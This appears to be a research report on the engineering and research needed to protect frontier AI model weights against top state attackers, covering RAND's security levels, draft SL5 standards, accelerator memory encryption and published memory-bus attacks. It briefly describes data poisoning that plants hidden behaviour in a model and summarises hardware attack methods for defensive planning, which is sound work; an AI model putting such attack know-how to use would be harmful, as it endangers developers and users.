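# Research and development needed before frontier AI weights can be protected against top state operations

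## What the highest security level asks for

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training, and they encode what it can do. During training, a program runs the model over a very large body of data and adjusts the weights a little at a time until the outputs are good enough. The finished weights are stored as files, and anyone with a copy can run the model. That makes the weights of frontier models, the most capable models of their time, worth stealing. States with large intelligence services are the hardest thieves to stop.

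Security Level 5 (SL5) is protection that could plausibly stop the most capable states from stealing model weights, even when they give the theft top priority. The term comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the nonprofit research organization RAND. The SL5 Task Force, a cross-industry group drafting a standard for SL5, says on its project page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, that current best practice at frontier developers falls short of this level.

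Stolen weights save a thief an unusual amount of work compared with a developer's other secrets, such as training data and source code. A RAND report cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and estimated that running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). The thief also needs the model's architecture, the layout into which the weights fit, but might infer it from the weights. Weights are also easier to guard than most of a developer's secrets, because an engineer can memorize an architecture but not terabytes of numbers.

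An owner cannot recall a stolen copy of a model. A company that serves a model over the internet can refuse a request or suspend an account, because the model runs on the company's own machines. A stolen copy runs without any contact with the developer, and its new holder can duplicate it at will. Thiergart (2025), co-leader of the SL5 Task Force, pointed out in the talk *Security* that a thief can also remove the model's safety training. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which a leading model of its day leaked irreversibly, citing press reports on a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

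### Where the weights lie

Weights are stored much of the time on disks in a data center, though Thiergart said in May 2025 that some were still on researchers' own hardware and laptops. They travel from storage over networks to the machines that run the model. Ordinary encryption works well both in storage and in transit because nothing needs to read the weights at those stages, and a thief who takes the disk or taps the cable gets nothing useful without the key.

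Weights are harder to protect while the model is running. Models run on accelerators, which are chips built for AI computation, such as graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's TPUs. During operation, the weights are held in the accelerators' high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory inside each chip's package. The system must normally decrypt the weights first because the arithmetic circuits need unencrypted numbers. A large model does not fit on one accelerator, so it is split across many. Anyone who can access an accelerator's memory can read the part of the model stored there for as long as the service is up.

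The host, an ordinary server processor and its software, controls the accelerator. It loads the weights, starts the programs and collects the results, so an attacker who takes over the host in a conventional server can usually take the weights too. The main defense is confidential computing, which runs a program in a hardware-protected area that the machine's owner and operating system cannot read.

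Such an area can be trusted only as far as there is evidence that it is genuine. That evidence begins with the root of trust, the small part of a chip that holds its identity keys and checks everything that starts after it. The chip can use it to produce an attestation, a signed statement of which device it is and which code it runs. Usually, the holder of a decryption key checks the attestation and releases the key only if the device and the code are the expected ones. RAND set stricter terms for weights. The key should originate inside the protected area and never leave it, and the area should run only audited, signed code that returns only the model's answers. The area should also withstand physical attack, which GPU versions of the technology did not in 2024.

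Even a well-built protected area can leak secret data through side channels, which are unintended signals such as timing or power use. Encryption doesn't prevent these leaks, because the signals come from the computation itself.

### Five attackers, five levels

RAND sorted cyber operations into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC1 to OC5) by the attackers' people, time, money and existing access, then defined a security level to match each class.

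| Attacker class | Comparable effort | Starting advantages | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | None | SL1: can likely thwart them |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure | SL2: can likely thwart most |
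| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far fewer resources | Major attack infrastructure; for the insider, access to sensitive systems | SL3: can likely thwart them |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, a year, up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications | SL4: can likely thwart most |
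| OC5: top-priority operations by the top such institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, several years, up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access developed over decades | SL5: could plausibly be claimed to thwart most |

Systems at the four lower levels are described as ones that "can likely" stop their attackers. In the last row, an SL5 system is described only as one that someone could plausibly claim stops most operations.

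The most capable states can also mount far fewer operations at OC5 than at OC4, a handful a year compared with more than 100, so SL5 is for a developer that expects to be one of very few targets. The task force's draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) gives as a primary case a laboratory close to fully automating its own AI research, whose models would be worth more for that research than for anything it sells.

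To assign protections to security levels, RAND listed 38 ways of getting at weights and had experts score each from 1 to 5 for every attacker class. Each point on the scale covers a 20-percentage-point range in the chance that a single operation succeeds against an average technology company with basic defences. For placing an agent among a company's job candidates, for example, the first three classes score 1 (at most 20 percent), OC4 scores 3 (40 to 60 percent) and OC5 scores 5 (above 80 percent). RAND then assigned each protective measure to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the relevant attack. Eight of the 38 attacks were likely out of reach for the first three classes but feasible for states, and a company that has only worried about criminals may have no defence against these attacks.

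### The SL5 benchmark

RAND drew up a benchmark for each level, listing the measures it estimated to be the minimum. It did not offer these lists as a compliance standard. The lists are cumulative, so SL5 includes everything in the four levels below it, including confidential computing, and adds measures that change how a developer works.

The largest addition is that all copies of the weights, except those in production use, must stay on a network with no outside connection. For production use, RAND proposed a purpose-built device that can run a model but cannot release its weights. Training and any research that needs direct access to the weights would happen inside the isolated network. Several people must review and approve anything that leaves. Data must be encrypted and carried out on media that hold at most 1% of the full weights, and no more than 50 gigabytes may leave per month across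 all routes.

That last limit is less strict than it looks, because 50 gigabytes a month adds up to 600 a year, more than half of a one-terabyte model, and a thief may not need all of it. RAND warned that a copy stored at four bits per weight could still perform well and that a quarter of some models might carry dangerous capabilities. For a one-terabyte model, most of the protection must therefore come from human review and from a rule carried over from SL4 that requires hardware to cap the output of every network connection. RAND gave 5 percent of the weights' size per year across all connections as an example of that cap, but noted that setting it properly needs more research.

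The benchmark also adds formal verification, a machine-checked mathematical proof that a design meets its specification. Unlike testing, which can only sample a chip's behavior, a proof covers every case within the specification. The benchmark limits this requirement to hardware that the security of the weights depends on, such as the components a protected machine uses to exchange data with the outside.

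The highest security level includes two measures against side channels. If a protected system has an outside connection, dedicated hardware adds noise and delays to the traffic so that an observer learns little from its timing. The model's running time must also be independent of the values of its weights. RAND put this second measure among the AI-specific defences, which it considered less reliable than most of the list because the field was so young.

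The benchmark also includes an "irrecoverable key policy". Most organizations keep a way to restore access when an employee loses a password or key, and an attacker who can deceive or bribe the people who run that process can use it too. SL5 allows no such process, so a developer that loses the key to an encrypted copy of its weights loses that copy permanently.

At SL5, the developer must write all software itself or get it from an extremely reliable source. Any hardware it does not build needs continuous vetting and a recommendation from a similarly reliable source. RAND suggested that the national security community might supply a short list of trusted providers. The industry was far from meeting these requirements. Even SL4, one level down, calls for a source-code audit of all hardware, and RAND named network cards and GPUs as a particularly large gap. RAND also doubted that the popular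 machine-learning software platforms would pass a strict review, because they depend on so much outside code.

Finally, the system must have eight independent security layers, compared with two at SL3 and four at SL4. A layer counts as independent if the security team believes it would hold even if every other layer failed. Testers attack each layer separately, and if any layer fails, the whole system fails the test. The reasoning is that OC5 attackers find unknown software flaws quickly, so a defender should expect to lose several layers at once. The doubling from level to level looks like a rule of thumb, so planners should probably not read much into the difference between seven layers and eight.

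Armed guards must watch the protected areas at all times, and nobody may work on the system alone. Inspectors must regularly check every device for drill holes or swapped cables, weekly in the report's example. Physical and other protection must equal what the US government requires for its most closely held intelligence, though the developer does not need government accreditation. If the system breaks down, engineers may not plug in an outside device to repair it, however long the outage lasts.

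### What RAND concluded in 2024

RAND concluded that achieving the SL5 benchmark was "currently not possible" and that developers needed more research and development before they could meet its requirements while supporting production models, which serve users. It also concluded that implementing all the measures would "likely require assistance from the national security community".

RAND (2024) used "not possible" to mean that nobody could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state with off-the-shelf products and standard industry principles, so several of the listed measures still had to be developed. It also said that it had left out any measure that required novel research or whose feasibility was unknown, which would make the obstacle unbuilt equipment rather than missing science. RAND's own account of the proposed device for production use fits this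 poorly, because it left open questions such as how accelerators would synchronize weights during training and how to stop an attacker from reconstructing the weights from the model's answers. The report's summary estimated that the critical measures would take perhaps five years to develop and deploy.

These judgements date from 2024 and rest mainly on interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen were current staff of frontier AI companies, eight of them in security, and the others included government and industry security specialists, former employees of AI companies and two specialists in insider threats. They agreed closely about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top two levels. Some held that the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, which would make most of the SL5 programme unnecessary. Others held that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation, which would mean the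 programme cannot work. Public evidence can do little to settle the disagreement, because many of the national security experts told RAND that the great majority of such operations never come to light. The interviewees did agree that confidential computing was feasible in the near term and would be a major improvement, though it was not yet ready for production.

A later draft by Thiergart and colleagues assumes the same attacker as the 2024 report, 1,000 people with up to $1 billion. The 2024 report dealt only with the theft of weights, but the draft also covers research secrets, the data that go into and come out of a model, and sabotage. It places the systems that have direct access to the weights in "weight enclaves", the most isolated part of the isolated network. In May 2025, Thiergart estimated, informally and without published figures, that most frontier laboratories were finishing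 SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. Whether SL5 is still out of reach is now in dispute. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that proven technologies already suffice for facilities that only run trained models, provided their operators accept tight limits on connectivity, software and physical access.

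## Sorting the missing parts into purchase, engineering and research

A planner can deal with a missing part in three ways. If a supplier already sells one that holds up against state attackers, the planner can order it, and the main risk is late delivery. If the principle works but nobody has made the product, engineers have to build it. If nobody knows whether the principle works, the planner can only fund research, which may produce nothing to install, and the plan would then need a way to do without the part. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that closing the industry's security gaps would require substantial investment in hardware, software, personnel and facilities, but grouping the investment this way doesn't separate the risks of purchase, engineering and research.

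Two published plans lead to very different ways of sorting the missing parts. Thiergart and colleagues want SL5 to be within reach by 2028 or 2029 and are unsure that suitable accelerators will exist by then. RAND holds that an SL5 facility for trained models "can be implemented today using proven technologies". Much of the disagreement arises because the facilities in the two plans would do different jobs.

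### A draft standard for 2028 or 2029

The draft by Thiergart and colleagues, version 0.1, contains 43 controls (individual security requirements) in ten families. It is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls, so each entry repeats the official text and then adds what SL5 needs beyond it. The draft covers the parts of SL5 that a developer must plan years ahead, such as buildings, chips and vetted staff, and leaves most ordinary controls to later editions. The task force wants a laboratory to be able to put SL5 into effect within six months of deciding to, which is possible only if the slow items are already in place.

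A developer can buy or commission much of what the draft requires. The rooms must follow the construction rules for the US intelligence community's most sensitive rooms, with shielding against stray radio signals, interlocking double doors and generally no windows. Racks that hold the weights need their own shielding, which must weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. Links between sites pass through two encryption devices in series from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. Ten of the 43 controls mainly refer the developer to existing federal guidance on supply-chain risk.

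Some of the missing parts already exist, but a private developer would need permission to obtain them. Only the government and its contractors have access to the strongest encryptors, which the National Security Agency certifies, and to the Trusted Foundry programme for vetted chip manufacture.

Eleven of the controls concern accelerators, and developers cannot meet them by purchase alone. The chip must hold its own identity keys, deny the host access to its memory, encrypt its links to other accelerators, run only signed code, attest to its state and resist physical attack. Commercial chips meet some of these requirements. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators depend on a protected area in the host's processor for memory isolation and code checks, and that commercial vendors leave physical attacks out of their threat models. Vendors have to add the missing features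 before a chip's design goes to the factory, so developers need to ask for them during design.

The equipment at the edge of a weight enclave also needs engineering. The draft relies on a hardware limit on outgoing data as the last barrier, but does not specify what the limit should be. There is also a gap in cross-domain solutions, which inspect and filter data passing between networks of different sensitivity. According to the NIST text that the draft reproduces, their more advanced functions are generally not available off the shelf.

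### What the draft leaves open

Thiergart and colleagues list 17 open questions and single out three as having large consequences for architecture or policy. One concerns external data. An attacker can plant text that gives a model a hidden behaviour during training, or write code that misleads a model reviewing it. The draft requires developers to hold all external data in a separate staging area until automated screening clears it, and to have people review anything the screening flags. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available detectors are not good enough against sophisticated attackers and that fixing this will take breakthroughs. A developer could therefore follow the procedure fully and still let poisoned data through.

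Another of the three is whether any long-distance network link can withstand attack by a state, even with several encryptors in series. Each weight enclave has to sit in one facility, with no direct network connection to another enclave, and any transfer above the outgoing limit must travel on encrypted physical media. That may rule out training one model across several sites. The draft includes a speculative form of training in which sites exchange updates once a day by physical delivery. For comparison, the accelerators in a single rack of Nvidia's Rubin generation can exchange 260 terabytes a second, according to VentureBeat.

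The remaining question is whether a private company can vet its staff well enough by itself or needs government help, possibly under new law. Somebody with the authority to decide this has to do so, and research funding will not speed up the decision. The same is true of several of the smaller questions, such as whether to isolate an enclave by rack, room or building, and what a company's certification of its own facility is worth.

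One of the smaller questions does need research, namely how to stop a compromised host from combining individually permitted operations to extract the weights. Thiergart and colleagues know of two promising defences, but it is uncertain whether either will work for the range of jobs a laboratory runs, from training models to studying their inner workings.

### RAND's sealed data center

RAND's "secure inference data center" would be used only for inference, which means running trained models. The design divides the facility into strictly separate parts connected by data diodes, devices that physically let data pass in only one direction. Messages between the parts use formally verified protocols. In RAND's "concept-to-circuit" method, designers keep features to a minimum, build them for this one purpose, and apply formal methods to the components that need the highest assurance.

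A diode on the inbound link prevents malicious code from sending anything back over that link. An outbound diode helps less by itself, because it can carry stolen weights as readily as answers. The protocol has to protect the weights by limiting what can leave and how fast.

The reasoning behind such a design is easier to follow in a set of slides by Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*. Comer works at RAND, and although the slides appeared four months before the RAND report and do not name it, the constraints match so closely that both probably come from the same line of work. Comer and Young used STPA, a method from safety engineering that begins with the losses an owner cannot accept and works out which constraints would prevent them. They wrote down the steps of the process and a generic architecture, cut every step and feature they could, defined what each controlling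 element must do, and repeated the exercise. It produced five decisions:

- The service may be slow and intermittent.
- The software is fixed, and there is no networking.
- The design is custom and special-purpose.
- Only restricted physical inputs may enter.
- As few people as possible work on site.

Each decision removes a problem the task force still has. Reviewers can check fixed software once instead of checking new code every week. A building without a network has no long-distance link to defend, and a small staff means fewer insiders to vet. A frozen model takes in no training data, so nobody can poison it in the building, though somebody may have done so before it arrived. Comer and Young concluded that the usual approach of adding security controls to a general-purpose system has "limited upside".

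Few customers could use these facilities. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and accepts that their constraints make them unsuitable for most other work.

RAND advises stakeholders to begin detailed design and prototyping, so "today" means that construction could start without waiting for a discovery. Anyone funding a prototype would first need to settle whether commercial accelerators count as proven technology in this setting. The claim is plausible if walls, guards and fixed software make up for the gaps in current chips. If the facility needs custom accelerators, those have to be developed first, and "today" means the start of a project lasting years.

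A larger limit is that a sealed data center protects a model only from the day the weights arrive. If the training cluster fell short of SL5, a state could already have copied the weights from it. RAND's design therefore cannot replace the task force's programme unless the owner is willing to trust everything that happened before delivery.

### Large-scale online service

Neither plan covers serving models to the public, which is the business of most frontier developers. The task force's network has no outside connections and supports a laboratory's own research. RAND's facility would respond slowly and intermittently, but a public service has to handle millions of users at once. RAND's 2024 report started from the basic premise that frontier models are constantly available online.

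The main proposal for that job is still a device that runs a model but cannot release its weights. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) calls it a secure weight module, a tamper-resistant enclosure that stores the weights, does all the computation and has only a minimal interface to the outside. Banks already use comparable devices, called hardware security modules, to guard cryptographic keys. Those contain fairly simple circuits, whereas a weight module needs effectively a full GPU inside the enclosure.

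Gekker and colleagues argue for the module because even the most advanced confidential computing depends on dozens of components, and an attacker who takes over any one of them can expose the weights. A single-purpose chip would also be more realistic to formally verify than a commodity processor with billions of transistors.

Leading firms estimate that tamper resistance against states will take 18 months to 4 years to develop. These firms would presumably sell it, so the lower figure may be too optimistic. The complete module is likely several years from production. Even a perfect enclosure would not stop customers from training a copy of a model on its answers. Designers of hardware security modules could draw on decades of cryptographic research into which operations are safe to expose, but Gekker and colleagues say nothing equivalent exists for AI inference.

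Confidential computing is much closer to use, but mainly for inference. Microsoft is working on it with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic. Gekker and colleagues still list extending it to training as a suggested project, and they say the gap between demonstrations and production systems is substantial.

Gekker and colleagues had expert workshop participants score possible priorities across all of AI security. Confidential computing came fourth for importance and the secure weight module eighth, but neither reached the top ten for cost-effectiveness, which weighs importance against effort and existing attention. The cost-effectiveness top ten consists mostly of standards, playbooks, shared information and similar measures. However, the scores compare hardware with other ways to improve AI security, and a funder who has already decided on SL5 needs hardware that those measures can't replace.

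### Doubts about the whole programme

This sorting assumes that SL5 is both necessary and possible. RAND's 2024 interviewees disagreed about both. Some were content with SL3, and others doubted that any system could withstand top state operations. RAND's published scores do not show how much the experts disagreed, because they are rough averages of opinion, and most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks. A middling score could mean that everyone thought an attack had even odds of success, or that half thought it hopeless and half thought it easy. RAND also cautioned that not every expert supported every conclusion.

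Later publications do not settle the matter, partly because many of the same people wrote them. Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav co-wrote both the 2024 report and *AI Security Priorities*, and Gekker appears in the acknowledgments of the task force's draft. Lahav and Gekker work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI laboratories. Gekker and colleagues disclose this interest, which bears more on their advice about audits and testing than on their hardware estimates. Agreement among these documents is still weaker evidence than agreement among independent sources would be.

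A planner can allow for the doubt by choosing the order of work. Confidential computing is worth having against criminals and insiders even if SL5 turns out to be unnecessary or hopeless, so it can go first. Heavily shielded racks are useful only if states would otherwise get in and the shielding can help keep them out. The pessimists' argument also seems weaker for a sealed building that runs one fixed program than for a public service. A state's great advantage is its stock of flaws that defenders don't know about, and the sealed building gives it far fewer places to look for them.

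### Technology readiness levels

Engineers often grade unfinished technology by technology readiness level (TRL), a scale NASA devised in the 1970s that now has nine levels. At level 1, researchers have observed a basic principle. At level 2 they have proposed a use for it, and at level 3 an experiment has shown that the critical function works. Components work together in a laboratory at level 4 and in realistic surroundings at level 5. At level 6 a prototype of the system works in realistic surroundings, and at level 7 a prototype works where the system will operate. At level 8 the finished system has passed its tests, and at level 9 it has worked in actual use. Roughly, a planner can buy technology at levels 8 and 9, while technology at levels 4 to 7 still needs engineering and anything lower needs research.

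A technology's readiness level depends on the conditions it must work in, which at SL5 include the attacker. VentureBeat cited a survey in which 18 percent of organizations already ran confidential computing in production, which is level 9 for a company that distrusts its cloud provider. The same chip is at a much lower level against an agency that can open the package and probe the memory. A system can also be at a lower level than its parts. Data diodes are at level 9, but a data center built around them starts much lower, which is why RAND can speak of proven technologies and still call for a prototype. The scale also doesn't measure how long development will take, and a technology can stay at level 3 for decades.

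The "work left" column below is a judgement based on the published descriptions, because Thiergart and colleagues do not grade their requirements this way and Gekker and colleagues estimate durations instead. "Offline inference" means inference in a sealed facility like RAND's, and "online inference" means inference through a public service.

| Missing part | Present state | Work left | Use it blocks |
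|---|---|---|---|
| Shielded buildings and racks | Government specifications exist | Purchase, planned years ahead | All |
| Accelerator that can shut out its host | Blackwell still depends on the host's processor | Engineering by chip vendors | Training, research, online inference |
| Accelerator that resists physical attack by a state | Outside commercial threat models; firms estimate 18 months to 4 years | Research, then engineering | Training, research, online inference; guards and walls may compensate offline |
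| Encrypted links between all accelerators in a cluster | An SL5 requirement that vendors must design into the chips | Engineering | Training, research, large-scale inference |
| Check on sequences of permitted operations | Two promising approaches, unproven across a laboratory's workloads | Research | Training and research most; fixed software eases the problem |
| Assurance that a chip has no hidden functions | Inspection and sample testing; full proof likely impractical for commodity chips | Research; engineering for small special-purpose chips | All |
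| Host that withstands takeover | Protection depends on dozens of components | Engineering | Training, research, online inference |
| Filters and data limits at the enclave boundary | Diodes proven; advanced filters rarely off the shelf; limits not set | Engineering | All |
| Long-distance links between sites | Encryptors on sale; their strength against states in doubt | Security analysis, possibly research | Training across several sites |
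| Detector for poisoned data | Too weak against sophisticated attackers | Research | Training, research |
| Secure weight module | Concept, several years from production | Research and engineering | Online inference |
| Limit on what a model's answers reveal | No established theory | Research | Online inference |
| Credible certification of a private facility | Self-certification proposed; its value uncertain | A decision, probably with government | All |

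## Encrypting accelerator memory and resisting physical attack

Securing memory is much of the difficulty in building an accelerator that withstands physical attack by a state. Nvidia's H100, the first commercial accelerator with confidential computing, keeps a running model's weights unencrypted in its high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

### What current accelerators protect

For *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), Gu, Stephen and colleagues used patents, presentations and experiments with Nvidia's open-source driver to work out how the H100 protects data, because Nvidia publishes few specifications. The chip sets aside most of its memory, 90 percent in their example, as a protected region. A hardware firewall blocks the host from reading that region directly, and data leave the region only in encrypted form. Each chip has an identity key burned into fuses at the factory and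 starts only firmware signed by Nvidia. It also wipes its memory before a new user takes over.

These measures control who can request the data but leave the data unencrypted. Anyone who connected a probe to the wires between the processor and its HBM could copy the weights. Gu and colleagues report that Nvidia excludes this attack from its threat model as "highly impractical in real-world scenarios", so the H100 relies on access control alone.

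Nvidia's white papers set the same limit. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) promises protection against "basic physical attacks", such as devices that tap the PCIe connection between host and accelerator. It excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" without defining them. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) listed the same included and excluded attacks, so the scope did not widen with the Blackwell generation.

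Both white papers also mention keys that encrypt "GPU memories", which could suggest that Blackwell encrypts its HBM. But this is weak evidence, because the same sentence appeared in the 2023 paper about the H100, and Gu and colleagues found no HBM encryption on that chip. The only other data the papers describe encrypting is data moving into or out of the GPU. For the newer Rubin generation, Nvidia claimed in July 2026 that confidential computing "is designed to secure data at rest, in transit, and in use". Access control without encryption would satisfy that wording, so a buyer planning for SL5 should ask Nvidia specifically whether Rubin encrypts its HBM.

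Other chip makers appear to offer less protection than Nvidia. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a survey of public documents by elsiejang1, concluded that AMD's Instinct accelerators have no protected area of their own and depend on the host's. It also found no hardware memory encryption on Google's TPUv7 or on Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips. The survey presents this as a difference from Nvidia, which is misleading for HBM, but the Google and Amazon chips also lack a documented equivalent of Nvidia's on-chip protected region. If a developer spreads a model over several kinds of accelerator, its weights are only as well protected as they are on the least secure kind.

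### How memory encryption works

A processor exchanges data with its memory in lines, typically 64 bytes long. A memory encryption engine at the edge of the chip encrypts each line on the way out and decrypts it on the way back. The chip generates the key at start-up and never releases it, so a probe on the memory wires picks up only ciphertext.

The server processors that already encrypt memory use AES-XTS and AES-XEX, according to *TEE Anchor* (2026). These algorithms mix the physical address into the calculation, so the same data encrypts differently at different addresses. But writing the same data to the same address again produces the same ciphertext until the key changes. An attacker watching the wires can therefore see when a value recurs and, if only a few values are possible, build a dictionary matching ciphertexts to values.

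This leak should matter less for weights than for cryptographic keys. The cipher works on 16-byte blocks, each of which holds 32 weights at four bits per weight. During inference, the system writes each block once and then only reads it, so an attacker has few repetitions to compare. A program that uses a cryptographic key, however, may write small intermediate values to the same place many times. An attacker who steals the keys may then be able to use them to request the weights.

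Encryption also doesn't stop an attacker from changing what is in memory. To detect changes, the engine needs an integrity code, a short tag that it computes from the line, its address and a secret key. It stores the code with the line and recomputes it on every read. If someone has altered the line or moved it from another address, the codes won't match and the chip can stop.

An integrity code does not show whether data is current. An attacker can record a line of memory together with its code, wait for the program to overwrite it, and put the old pair back. The check passes because the old code matches the old line. A freshness counter prevents this. It increases with every write and is used to compute both the ciphertext and the code. A restored line then fails the check because its counter is out of date. The counter also makes repeated writes of the same value produce different ciphertext,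 which prevents the leak described above.

Counters are easy to maintain on a connection between two devices. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe how the host and the GPU each count the messages between them, so that a recorded message fails if someone resends it. Memory needs a counter for every line, and 192 GB contains three billion lines. That is too many counters to keep on the processor, so they have to go into the memory they protect, where an attacker could roll them back too. Designers usually arrange them in a tree, where each level protects the counters below it and only the top stays on the chip. A single read may then require several more to check the counters.

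Without freshness protection, an attacker who can write to memory can return any part of it to an earlier state. That could restore a permission the software had withdrawn or make a program repeat a step with old settings. The weights need little of this protection during inference, because they don't change after loading and a single version number could cover all of them. The tables and commands that control the accelerator do change, and an attacker would gain most by rolling those back. They occupy little of the memory, so a designer might give full counters only to them. Training is harder to protect because every step rewrites the weights, although it does so in bulk and on a predictable schedule.

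The consumer version of Intel's SGX technology varied its encryption on every write. According to *TEE Anchor*, this design resisted the attacks that succeed against current servers, and Intel discontinued it partly because of performance.

### What it would cost on an accelerator

An engine that encrypts one 16-byte block per cycle at 2 GHz handles 32 GB/s. Blackwell reads its HBM at 8 TB/s, so it would need 250 of these engines in parallel to keep up. Nvidia lists Rubin's HBM bandwidth at up to 22 TB/s, which would require 688 engines.

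An 8-byte integrity code for each 64-byte line adds 12.5 percent to the data. If the codes travel with their lines, they also use bandwidth.

| | 8 TB/s accelerator | Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| HBM capacity | 192 GB | 288 GB |
| Encryption engines needed | 250 | 688 |
| Codes to cover the full capacity | 24 GB | 36 GB |
| Data that fit if the codes share the HBM | 171 GB | 256 GB |
| Bandwidth left for data | 7.1 TB/s | 19.6 TB/s |

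The engines appear to need only a small share of the chip's transistors. At two million transistors each, a deliberately generous assumption, 688 engines would use 1.4 billion of Rubin's 336 billion, or about 0.4 percent. Their power consumption is harder to estimate and would have to be measured on a prototype.

Integrity codes could slow language models more because, according to Nvidia, the memory system limits how fast a model generates its answer. Losing 11 percent of the bandwidth could reduce speed in that phase by close to 11 percent. A full set of 8-byte counters would take another 36 GB on Rubin, not including the tree. Longer lines, with one 8-byte code for every 512 bytes, would reduce the space needed for codes to 4.5 GB. Accelerators read weights in long runs, so they would seldom fetch data just to check a code, but small scattered reads would get slower.

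Encryption without codes or counters takes up no memory capacity and defeats a probe that only reads data. It is probably the first feature to request for a buyer worried mainly about theft. Codes and counters protect against an attacker who can also write to the HBM. Writing is harder than reading and matters more for sabotage.

### The memory-bus attacks of 2025

Intel and AMD already encrypt the main memory of their servers, known as DDR. Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, all published in 2025, got around that encryption, each using an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot. They targeted the companies' confidential-computing products. Intel's SGX protects a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine.

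| Attack | Approximate equipment cost | Systems affected | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | $50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Access to protected memory on Intel; a way to pass off altered software as genuine on AMD |
| WireTap | Up to about $1,000 | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon processors with DDR4 | A key that signs attestations |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Keys that sign attestations, from fully updated machines |

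Battering RAM used an interposer to make two memory addresses lead to the same physical location, so that an attacker could reach protected data through an unprotected address. Processors check for such duplicates when they start, but *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) notes that the interposer avoided this check by creating them later.

The WireTap and TEE.fail attacks observed memory traffic without altering it. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) describes the method as building a dictionary from ciphertext to plaintext, which works because the encryption varies only with the memory address. The TEE.fail attack extended this method to DDR5, the current generation of server memory, including on systems with Intel's Xeon 6 processors.

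A stolen attestation key is more useful to an attacker than a look at one machine's memory, because it lets an unprotected computer pass as a protected one. A developer's key server could then send the thief the key that decrypts the weights. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* reported that the stolen keys also work against Nvidia's confidential computing, which depends on a protected area in the host.

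Neither AMD nor Intel promised a fix. AMD stated in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigation because physical attacks were out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel said the new research did not change its position that such attacks were out of scope. Nertney and Mandakolathur list protection from DDR interposers among Nvidia's goals, but leave the host's memory to "facilities provided by the CPU vendors", and those vendors exclude the attack. A developer who buys Nvidia accelerators with an AMD or Intel host processor therefore has no supplier that takes responsibility for preventing this attack.

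*TEE Anchor* argues that a real fix requires a new encryption engine inside the processor and that waiting for one is unrealistic as of 2026. It proposes adding an endorsement by the organization that holds the machine. A laboratory that owns its building could do something similar by having its key server release weights only to machines in its inventory. That would stop a thief who has a stolen key and a computer elsewhere, but an insider could still tap a machine in the inventory.

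KU Leuven (2025), whose researchers developed Battering RAM, listed data center maintenance staff among those who could access the motherboard and warned that the attack leaves no trace. Weekly inspections for altered hardware, which RAND gives as an example, would find an interposer left in place but could miss one installed and removed between inspections. The rule against working alone therefore matters more here than the inspections.

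### Attacking the accelerator's package

An interposer needs a slot, which HBM lacks because its memory stacks sit inside the accelerator's package, joined to the processor by thousands of microscopic connections beneath the cooling plate. Rubin's HBM4 doubles the width of that interface, so an attacker has more wires to tap at once. Opening the package without breaking those connections is delicate. To read the weights, the attacker must also keep the chip running or act very quickly, because HBM loses its contents soon after losing power.

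That is good protection against a technician with an hour alone in a server room, but much weaker protection against an OC5 attacker. A state can buy the same accelerators and destroy as many as it needs to perfect the method. It then needs time with one that is running, which is difficult to get in a guarded building but much easier if the state controls the staff. One accelerator may also yield a useful share of a model. Rubin's 288 GB of memory could hold 29 percent of a one-terabyte model, slightly more than the quarter that worried RAND.

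The identity key may be easier to steal, because it is stored in fuses, which keep their contents without power. A thief could take a failed or stolen accelerator to a laboratory, remove the packaging and spend months examining the chip under microscopes and probing its wires. With the key, the thief could make another device pass as a genuine accelerator. Designers can cover sensitive wiring with a fine protective mesh, or have the chip derive the key at each start from tiny manufacturing variations so that it never stores the key in readable form. Operators can also revoke the key of every accelerator that leaves service.

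Attackers can sometimes extract a chip's secrets without a microscope. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes how researchers used software alone to extract the root secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan server processors. They exploited flaws in how the chip decrypted its firmware and in the controller that protects its fuses, so encrypting memory would not have stopped the attack.

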